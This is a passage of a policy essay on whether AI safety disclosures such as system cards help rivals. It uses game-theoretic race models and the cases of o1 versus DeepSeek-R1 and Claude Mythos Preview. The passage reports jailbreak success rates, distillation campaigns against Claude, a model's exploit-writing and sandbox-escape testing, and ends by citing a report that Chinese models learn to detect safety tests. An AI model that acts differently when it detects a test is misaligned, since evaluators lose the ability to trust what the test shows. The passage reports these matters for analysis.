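In the worked example, a disclosure that closes half of any gap turns 12 months into 6 and 3 months into 1.5, which changes no decisions. If it closes three quarters, 12 months becomes 3 and 3 months becomes about three weeks. Either follower can then win, but only by skipping its tests. At a cost of 6, the disclosure then raises the chance of skipping from zero to 100%, instead of to 50%. At a cost of 4, the follower skips with or without the disclosure, so the benefit disappears. Decisions change once the disclosure closes two thirds of the gap, because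 a follower that started 12 months behind is then within four months of the leader.

Sharing methods can also persuade a follower to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the follower agrees to stay out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A system card can't secure such an agreement, because the follower can read it without promising anything.

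### Disclosure that teaches safeguards

Suppose instead that the leader publishes and uses a safety test that takes two months rather than four. The leader now launches after two months. The closer follower, three months behind, would launch too late even if it skipped its own tests, so neither follower has any reason to skip. But if the leader still took four months, the closer follower could win by skipping.

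A safeguard that makes a hasty launch less harmful could also make hasty launches more common. It could reduce what the follower loses by skipping tests from 6 to 4, and an uninformed follower that used to test would then skip. Each hasty launch would do less damage, so total damage could rise or fall.

Companies can also disclose that they are being careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that set their own pace while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, two selfish firms may race, or they may hold each other back by threatening to resume the race. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.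 A system card published on release day does little to solve this problem. Openness by one firm also does little, because that firm still can't see whether the secretive one is cheating.

Openness can make a race worse even when both sides are open. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rival is rational. When trust is moderate, faster detection at first makes the outcome worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. The firms stop early again only when detection becomes very fast.

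In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such races. They paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but carried a growing risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to the volunteers' choices, contrary to the preregistered prediction. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people chose unsafe development more often after seeing their opponent do so, and were more likely to switch to safe development after seeing their opponent choose it. This fits the idea that a company can encourage caution in others by documenting its own.

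Volunteers also made more unsafe choices when they fell behind, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. They don't seem to have acted like the distant follower in the worked example, who stops cutting corners, perhaps because each unsafe move gained them half a step and so they may seldom have been too far behind to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, supports the worked example's prediction only under certain conditions. If the rivals are moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable, the follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

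### Rivals who doubt what they read

A follower may suspect that the leader is exaggerating. In the worked example, suppose the disclosure is right with probability a, and the follower believes it with that probability. At a cost of 6, a follower that reads "3 months" skips testing only if a is above 60%. At a cost of 4, a follower that reads "12 months" tests only if a is above 60%. Below that level, disclosure does not change the follower's decision in either case.

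The leader has a reason to exaggerate, since a discouraged follower is less likely to overtake it. But a false claim can also provoke the follower. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and US Air Force estimates also put the Soviet Union far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the belief in a Soviet lead drove a risky American build-up, which credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented. By 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Most of the American build-up came after that, with more than 1,000 missiles produced by 1965. So although the case is good evidence that a false boast can alarm a rival, it is weak evidence that accurate information would have calmed the United States.

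Gill notes that how much a disclosure helps a rival depends partly on how much detail the leader must release to be believed. Publishing the full set-up of a test is more convincing than publishing only the score, but it reveals more of the method for rivals to copy. An outside tester can reduce this conflict by vouching for the result, as auditors do when a drug company publishes trial results without the details of the drug.

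### What decides the sign in practice

The most important factor is how the size of the lead compares with the time a follower can save by cutting safety work. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, as David Sacks estimates, one of them could overtake the American leader by skipping tests only if the tests took more than six months. Testing a single model before release probably takes much less time. Learning the leader's position is therefore more likely to tempt American competitors to cut safety work, because they are probably closer behind. A Chinese developer might still respond as Ding describes, by making its next investment sooner.

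How much a developer loses by skipping safety tests matters almost as much. Chinese rules don't require dangerous-capability tests, so developers there presumably lose little by skipping them. In the worked example, a follower with little to lose already skips when it doesn't know the gap, so disclosure can only make it more careful. Stricter Chinese rules could raise the loss past the break-even point, where news of a close race does harm. If the rules were strict enough, no news would make skipping worthwhile.

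The danger of disclosure also depends on decisiveness, meaning how much coming first is worth. A company that launches a chatbot a month late can still sell it, so decisiveness is low, which favours openness. If the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead, decisiveness would be high, and publishing where companies stand in a close race would be more dangerous.

If a rival has already measured the leader's model by using it, only the methods and safeguards in the card can still affect what the rival does. The effect of the methods depends on how much time they save. For a follower six months behind, with tests that take two months, skipping the tests could win the race only if the card saved more than four months. A card that saved one month would shorten the American lead but not change the follower's safety decisions.

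## OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and the routes by which rivals learn

The race models leave open how much a rival learns from a system card. The first reasoning models offer a way to check, because OpenAI and DeepSeek both published a good deal about them. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. It published a system card but withheld the full text of the model's reasoning. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model, but no dangerous-capability results.

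OpenAI described o1's dangers but hid most of its method, while DeepSeek explained how it built R1 without describing the model's dangers. If o1's system card helped DeepSeek build R1, there is a fair chance that DeepSeek's detailed account would show some sign of it.

### What OpenAI made public

OpenAI's disclosures about o1 came in four forms:

- **The launch post.** OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained the general approach. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for success, to improve the model's chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering). OpenAI also printed the chain of thought for a handful of difficult problems.
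- **The performance charts.** Two charts in the post plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against computing power. Accuracy rose steadily with more computing power in training, and also with more time spent thinking about each question. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, had solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.
- **The system card.** OpenAI rated the o1 models a medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cyberattacks and autonomous action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.
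- **The product.** Users could put their own questions to o1-preview. They saw its answers and a summary of its reasoning, which a model had written.

The charts were probably the most valuable of these to a company trying to build its own reasoning model. They showed that results kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power, which a laboratory would want to know before committing its chips to the approach. But they didn't show how to choose the training problems, design the rewards or keep a long training run stable.

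The system card gave rivals much less to learn from. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but couldn't enable non-experts to create one. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* points out that OpenAI released o1-preview before finishing a hands-on laboratory test. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A competitor could learn from the card that o1 was not yet very dangerous by OpenAI's standards, but that wouldn't show it how to build a similar model or give it much reason to hurry.

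OpenAI did describe one useful safety technique, though in the launch post. It had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, and o1-preview scored 0.84 on one jailbreak-resistance test, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. A competitor that copied this technique would mostly get a model that was harder to misuse.

OpenAI's decision about what to hide suggests how it ranked these risks. Its reasons for withholding the raw chain of thought included user experience, the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took the last reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on the reasoning. So OpenAI published its risk tests on the same day that it withheld text a rival could have used as training data.

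### How much of the method DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek's paper on the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows which earlier work the project built on, and some of the most important parts of that work are older than o1. The paper gives no start date for the project.

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a large language model that it had trained to predict text. It then trained this model on problems whose answers a computer can check, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The training repeats four steps:

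1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct.
3. The algorithm gives each answer a score of (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, within a limit on how far the model can move at once.

If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Comparing answers within a group saves money because the older method needs a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer should do.

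DeepSeek's researchers published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In August they published a system for proving theorems that learned from the feedback of proof-checking software, a method closely related to learning from checkable answers. DeepSeek was therefore working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 was announced, and it can't have got GRPO from o1's system card.

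With this method alone, and without worked examples of reasoning, a version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of AIME problems to 71.0%. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and then added further rounds of training, after which R1 solved 79.8% of the problems.

DeepSeek may still have benefited from knowing that a model like o1 was possible, even without knowing how to build one. Its researchers credit o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and they write that no earlier method had matched o1's general reasoning. They also use o1's published scores as their main target. But they cite OpenAI's launch post for o1, not its system card.

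DeepSeek's researchers evidently had to work out the training method themselves. They report two approaches that failed: rewarding the model for each step of its reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible steps. In 2023, OpenAI researchers published work on rewarding individual steps. If OpenAI's disclosures about o1 had revealed the right method, DeepSeek would have had little reason to try these approaches, unless it had already done so before o1's release in September 2024.

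Even so, learning from o1 that a reasoning model could be built may have helped rivals a lot. Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost the equivalent of only $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. When the last step is this cheap, a company that already has a good base model may mainly need to know that the step is worth taking. Alibaba also released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. The dates don't show whether DeepSeek and Alibaba were already close to building such models when o1 appeared or whether o1 quickly changed what they worked on.

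The idea of giving a model more time to think was public before o1. Other researchers published a paper in August 2024 arguing that giving a model more computing power when it answers can improve results more than making it larger. OpenAI then showed with o1 how far the idea could go. DeepSeek would have learned that from the launch post, the product or the news, even if OpenAI had never written a system card.

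American companies could also learn from DeepSeek. They could read about its training methods, including the ones that failed, and download the model. The third premise of the argument against disclosure is that rivals publish nothing comparable. In this case, that is true of safety results but false of methods. Competitors can use methods to build better models, so DeepSeek arguably gave away more than OpenAI did.

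### The safety results DeepSeek added in *Nature*

DeepSeek published its safety results for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It ran four kinds of test:

- six public safety benchmarks
- 1,120 questions of its own, in Chinese and English, on subjects such as drugs, privacy and religious discrimination
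- a larger set of questions in 50 languages
- its own questions again, combined with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232

DeepSeek tested R1 both on its own and with the filter it runs on its official service. The filter flags conversations that contain certain keywords and sends them to another DeepSeek model for review.

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
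|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score, six public benchmarks | 85.9% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Safety score, 50 languages | 74.2% | 85.9% | not tested | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Unsafe answers, DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Unsafe answers, the same questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 12.1% | 30.4% | 26.2% |

(High numbers are good in the first two rows and bad in the last two.)

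With jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it, and people who download R1 don't get the filter. The American models had whatever filters their owners run, so the first column fairly compares what a malicious user could get from each company, but not the models themselves. By the time DeepSeek published these numbers, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, 10.9 million times.

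DeepSeek was frank about some of this. It warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous plans, for example for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable. It advised other companies running R1 to add a filter, and published the instructions its own filter uses. But it described the model's safety without a filter as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table.

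DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1 included no tests of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or act on its own for long periods. Even the questions about cybercrime tested only whether the model would give an improper answer. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique on a Springer Nature site, calls the evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests were static, whereas real attackers keep looking for new methods. US government testers later ran their own tests on DeepSeek's models.

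These tests show DeepSeek using American safety work. One of the six benchmarks is a published Anthropic collection of attacks on a model. DeepSeek also took several of the scores from a Stanford University leaderboard and used GPT-4o to judge which answers to its own questions were unsafe. DeepSeek used all of this to check R1, and none of it would have made R1 more capable. This fits the sixth premise, that what rivals learn from safety disclosures does little to help them build a stronger model. It is weaker evidence that American disclosure norms had spread, because the results appeared with a peer-reviewed article and the journal may have wanted them.

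### Copying a model through its answers

The main American accusation against DeepSeek was that it used distillation to train its models. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made it within days of R1's release (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). OpenAI began raising the issue privately at about the same time, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) formally accused DeepSeek of running organized distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train both R1 and V3.

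DeepSeek's answer in the *Nature* supplement is a partial denial that covers only the base model. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It said that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but that it had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of that training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness, concluded that DeepSeek had not fully explained where it got the data used to turn V3 into R1.

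R1-Zero is the best evidence in DeepSeek's favor. It learned to reason without any examples to copy, and OpenAI was hiding o1's full reasoning. But R1-Zero started from a base model whose training data may have included answers from OpenAI's models, and the agencies' accusation also covers V3 and the finished R1. Distillation could have made R1 better or cheaper without being the source of its central method.

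DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's output, a technique called distillation. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of AIME problems, more than Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which is over four times as large. For a 32-billion-parameter model, distillation worked better than DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. A small developer with access to a strong model's reasoning may therefore do better by training on it than by using a published training method.

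In 2026 the American companies began to say how much copying they had detected. The first three figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the last comes from ClawBeat's summary of a news report, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Made public |
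|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba (one campaign) | 151 million | September 2026 |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the main supervised stage of R1's training, in which a model learns by imitating set answers. An exchange with Claude isn't necessarily a usable example, but MiniMax had about 16 times that number of exchanges and Alibaba nearly 190 times. DeepSeek had less than a fifth of that number, though still far more than the few thousand solutions used at the start of R1's training. Anthropic did not link DeepSeek's exchanges to R1.

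OpenAI made similar accusations. On February 12, 2026, it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. On September 30, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

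According to Anthropic, it released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. A rival changing course after a release is the kind of timing evidence needed to support the second premise. But MiniMax was after the model's answers, and it could have done the same if Anthropic had published no system card and nothing else about the model except its name.

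The figures come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic uses them to argue for export controls on chips, and both companies would gain if Washington hindered their Chinese competitors. The figures also measure only how much the accused companies took, not how much it helped them. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy and significantly shortens their development times. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. According to ASIS International, the White House official Michael Kratsios also acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that distilled products may only appear to match the originals on select benchmarks.

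Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published a Chinese reply, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-run *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but objects to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. According to Fortune (2026), it is disputed where standard industry practice ends.

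The American companies have since tried to close this route. Anthropic reports that it has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on new accounts and shared information with other laboratories and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. Direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

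### How much the system card added

Two other routes, theft and hiring, are harder to measure, and neither has a public tally like Anthropic's count of exchanges. In April 2026 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that distillation is only one way for Chinese companies to get American technology. In her written testimony, Toner (2026) lists computer intrusions and insiders as others, and says they could expose algorithms, training data and hardware, among other things. A successful theft could give a rival the weights or the training code, which no system card contains. Hiring can transfer some of the same knowledge legally, since engineers remember which experiments failed. DeepSeek's list of R1's authors marks several who have left the company, so its own methods have presumably spread this way too.

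If OpenAI had not published o1's system card, DeepSeek would have lacked a set of risk ratings that its researchers never cited and that had no obvious use in training R1. Without the launch post, it would have lacked the clearest public statement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought works and keeps improving with more computing power. That might have delayed DeepSeek by some weeks or months, although it was already close to the method. If OpenAI had not released the product, other companies would eventually have found out that it had something new, but they could not have tested it or trained on its answers.

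A company trying to build a better model would therefore seem to learn almost nothing new from o1's system card. This supports the fifth and sixth premises, at least for o1, because DeepSeek could get the most useful facts elsewhere and the rest of the card would not have helped it. The first premise holds only weakly, in that the card contained risk findings that DeepSeek lacked. This case provides no evidence for the second premise, that rivals can use such information to catch up.

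If any of OpenAI's publications helped DeepSeek, it was most likely the launch post. This is a problem for the case against disclosure because a launch post is advertising. A company that stopped writing system cards would still publish posts telling customers what its new model could do, and competitors could read those posts too.

The result might not apply to every later card. OpenAI rated o1 a low risk for cyberattacks, so it had no startling capability to announce in the card, and a rival could check most claims by using the model. Rivals could learn considerably more from a detailed card for a more dangerous model that outsiders can't use, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The measures against distillation also tend to make detailed cards more informative to rivals. Toner argues, however, that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse for withholding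 information that could help governments.

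## Claude Mythos Preview: a detailed report on a withheld model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organizations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. It also published a system card of about 245 pages, its first for a model without a general release, and a long technical post on the model's hacking ability.

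The argument that rivals learn little from disclosure is hardest to defend for Claude Mythos Preview, because Chinese developers could not query or distil the model. For the first few weeks, most of what they could know about it came from documents that Anthropic and its testers chose to publish.

### What Anthropic published and what it held back

The cyber tests take up only seven pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, go into more detail, especially about flaws in real software. Between them, the two documents compare the model with Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, on three demanding tests:

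| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions (the CyberGym benchmark) | 83% | 67% |
| Turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits | 181 successes, apparently in 250 attempts | 2 successes in several hundred attempts |
| Take full control of programs from about 1,000 open-source projects | 10 programs | None |

(An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't.)

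The Firefox result is narrower than it appears, because the test left out some of the browser's normal defences and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. But when Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name in the card, gave an early version of the model simulated networks to attack. It completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated test environment). The testers regarded these results as the minimum the model could do, because it was still improving when it reached its computing limit.

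Carlini and colleagues also used the model to search real software for flaws. They report thousands that the model rated high or critical, and say that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw was 27 years old. Human experts checked 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating in 89% of them. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

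Anthropic held back the details of most of these flaws because over 99% of them were still unfixed. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can check that it produces the same code. This proves that Anthropic had the finding in April, without revealing the details to attackers or competitors before the fix.

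Anthropic also withheld the full explanation for an unusually fast improvement in its models. The card attributes the improvement to specific advances by human researchers, but calls the details "research-sensitive". Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information privately.

### What a competent rival could learn

| Kind of content | What Anthropic disclosed | Likely value to a rival developer |
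|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Scores, numbers of flaws, costs and failures | High at first, as proof that the jump was possible |
| Test methods | Tasks, numbers of attempts, grading and the basic software around the model | Some saved work |
| Safeguards | Who gets access, what Anthropic monitors and what it plans to block later | Low |
| Decision rules | Why Anthropic restricted the model and why it judged other risks low | Low, except for the evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress |

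The capability results are the clearest example so far of an existence proof. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A rival that expected the same of the next generation would have been very wrong, and would have learned so from the April results. Rivals could also learn from the cost figures that a company could get results like these without an enormous budget for running the model.

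Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A rival could conclude that it didn't need secret training data on hacking. But the leading Chinese developers were already trying to improve all three skills, so the finding gave them little reason to change their plans.

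Of the four kinds, test methods seem the most likely to contain a recipe. The post explains the set-up in enough detail for a skilled team to build something similar, but Anthropic had used the same simple set-up in earlier work, and CyberGym was already public. A rival could use the tests to measure its own model or, more worryingly, to train it, since a program can check many of the results automatically. Automatic checking also made mathematics problems useful for training R1. But a test can only reward a model when it succeeds, so the developer still needs a model strong enough to succeed sometimes. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added to the public material on testing.

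The safeguards section mostly describes the three categories of use that Anthropic monitors: use that is almost never innocent, use that is sometimes innocent but very dangerous, and ordinary security work that attackers could also do. Anthropic didn't block any of these for its vetted partners, but it planned to block the first category and much of the second in future models for the general public. Another developer could copy this policy, which would probably make everyone safer.

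The passage most revealing to a competitor discusses whether AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic put its models' scores on a single scale, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. Progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic split the data. Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that they were about four times as productive with the model as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of research, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

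These figures suggest that human researchers at Anthropic had found an advance that its rivals might not have found. That could make a rival invest sooner, as in Ding's model of a laboratory whose warning reveals that it has pulled ahead, but it doesn't help the rival find the same advance. Publishing the evidence a company uses to justify its decision rules can do harm, even if the rules themselves are harmless to publish.

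### How long the information stayed exclusive

Anthropic could hardly have kept the model's abilities secret for long. Project Glasswing depended on many organizations using the model to find flaws, and software companies normally announce the flaws they fix, so a rival could have noticed the increase without reading a system card. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

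The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks and noted that AI models' cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

By June rivals could also use a public model with some of the same abilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has scores for both. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking exercises and Mythos Preview 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can take an attack on a known flaw, Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7%. (CAISI ran both models without some of the filters that ordinary users face, so a rival using the public version of GPT-5.5 would have seen somewhat less.)

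The fifth premise, that rivals already know most of what a card contains or can easily find it out, therefore does not hold for Mythos Preview in April but becomes more plausible by June. Anthropic mainly let its rivals know that a jump of this size was possible, perhaps one or two months before they would otherwise have learned it.

Epoch AI's review also shows how an outsider can check a company's claims once enough results are public. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, taking many of the scores from companies' own system cards and launch posts. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where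 both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws was weaker. The surge in reported flaws could reflect higher spending, since Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked software library, and curl's maintainers saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

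Defenders learned from this that they could start looking for flaws without waiting for access to Mythos Preview. A rival developer could learn from it too. If Epoch AI is right, a Chinese company could find many flaws by spending more on a model it already had, but would need a better model to exploit them as reliably.

### A target and a warning in China

Jie Tang of Z.ai was replying to Elon Musk on X when he promised in June to match Mythos, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic had clearly given him a target, but his promise doesn't show that the target came from the system card, because Mythos would have been just as famous if Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing without any test scores. The promise also doesn't show that Z.ai changed its plans, because the company released GLM-5.2 that same month and must have begun work on it earlier.

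Chinese officials seem to have taken Mythos more as a warning. ChinaTalk cites a July 7 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, and that some future models might be kept from the public altogether. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping praised openness but called for systems for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

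Several Chinese interests conflict in this debate. Open models win foreign users and help domestic companies, but one that can break into computer networks could be used against China's own state-owned companies, whose security ChinaTalk describes as notoriously poor. The people with enough technical knowledge to brief the government mostly work for companies that want to release models. Several of ChinaTalk's writers thought a staged release modelled on Glasswing was the most likely outcome or tied for most likely, though one expected the government to keep such a model secret.

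The warning had little visible effect on testing at first. ChinaTalk noted that the Chinese government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 after Mythos without obvious scrutiny. Chen reports that the safety benchmark the industry ministry began building in July covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of these categories tests how well a model can attack a computer network, the ability that had made Mythos alarming.

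Z.ai's behaviour changed more noticeably with GLM-5.3 in August. It announced the model before releasing the weights and at first limited access to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). According to another report, subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model, so the limits may not have been as strict as Anthropic's. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety reasons for delaying an open release.

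The launch had a lot in common with Anthropic's. According to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), Z.ai said the model had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, one of them in 40-year-old code. Z.ai also compared GLM-5.3 directly with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Two months earlier, Z.ai had published no cyber benchmark results of its own for GLM-5.2, as CAISI had pointed out.

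Z.ai copied Anthropic's staged release, its help for defenders and its way of reporting results. This is some of the better evidence for the seventh premise, that Chinese developers adopt disclosure practices partly because American developers follow them. But Z.ai also had other reasons to be careful, including the regulators' discussions in July and the prospect of more outside testing. Publishing a count of flaws is also good publicity, so Z.ai may have been copying Anthropic's marketing as much as its safety practice.

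Mythos therefore became both a target and a warning. In trying to match it, Z.ai developed an ability that the company then thought dangerous enough to delay a release. Anthropic gave private details to defenders and a public warning to everyone else, which is roughly the approach that worked best in Ding's model, though a single case can't show whether it lowered the overall risk.

### Whether Chinese developers caught up faster

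If the April disclosures sped up Chinese developers, the capability lag should have become shorter. There are several estimates from before and after:

| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best Chinese and American models from 2023, on a general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI (2026), May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, in five fields | About 8 months |
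| DeepSeek's own test results, as CAISI interpreted them | The same model, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore | The same model's cyber ability, against Mythos | 3 to 6 months |
| David Sacks, June | The overall American lead | 6 to 9 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, released in June, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
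| Ahmed, November | Chinese models in general | Possibly up to 9 months |

(The figures for GLM-5.2 count from the release of the American model that CAISI found most similar: GPT-5.2 in December 2025 overall, and Opus 4.6 in February 2026 for cyber.)

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in the same month as the Mythos disclosures, so they can hardly have influenced it, and estimates of its lag belong to the period before them. By CAISI's measure, the lag fell from about eight months in April to about six in June. This is weak evidence that the disclosures sped up Chinese developers, because six months is well within the earlier range, the two models come from different companies, and CAISI changed some of its tests in between.

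Estimates for V4 Pro range from two to eight months. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek's public assessment of itself was more modest than its scores suggested. Neo Research's estimate of three to six months was consistent with that assessment, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

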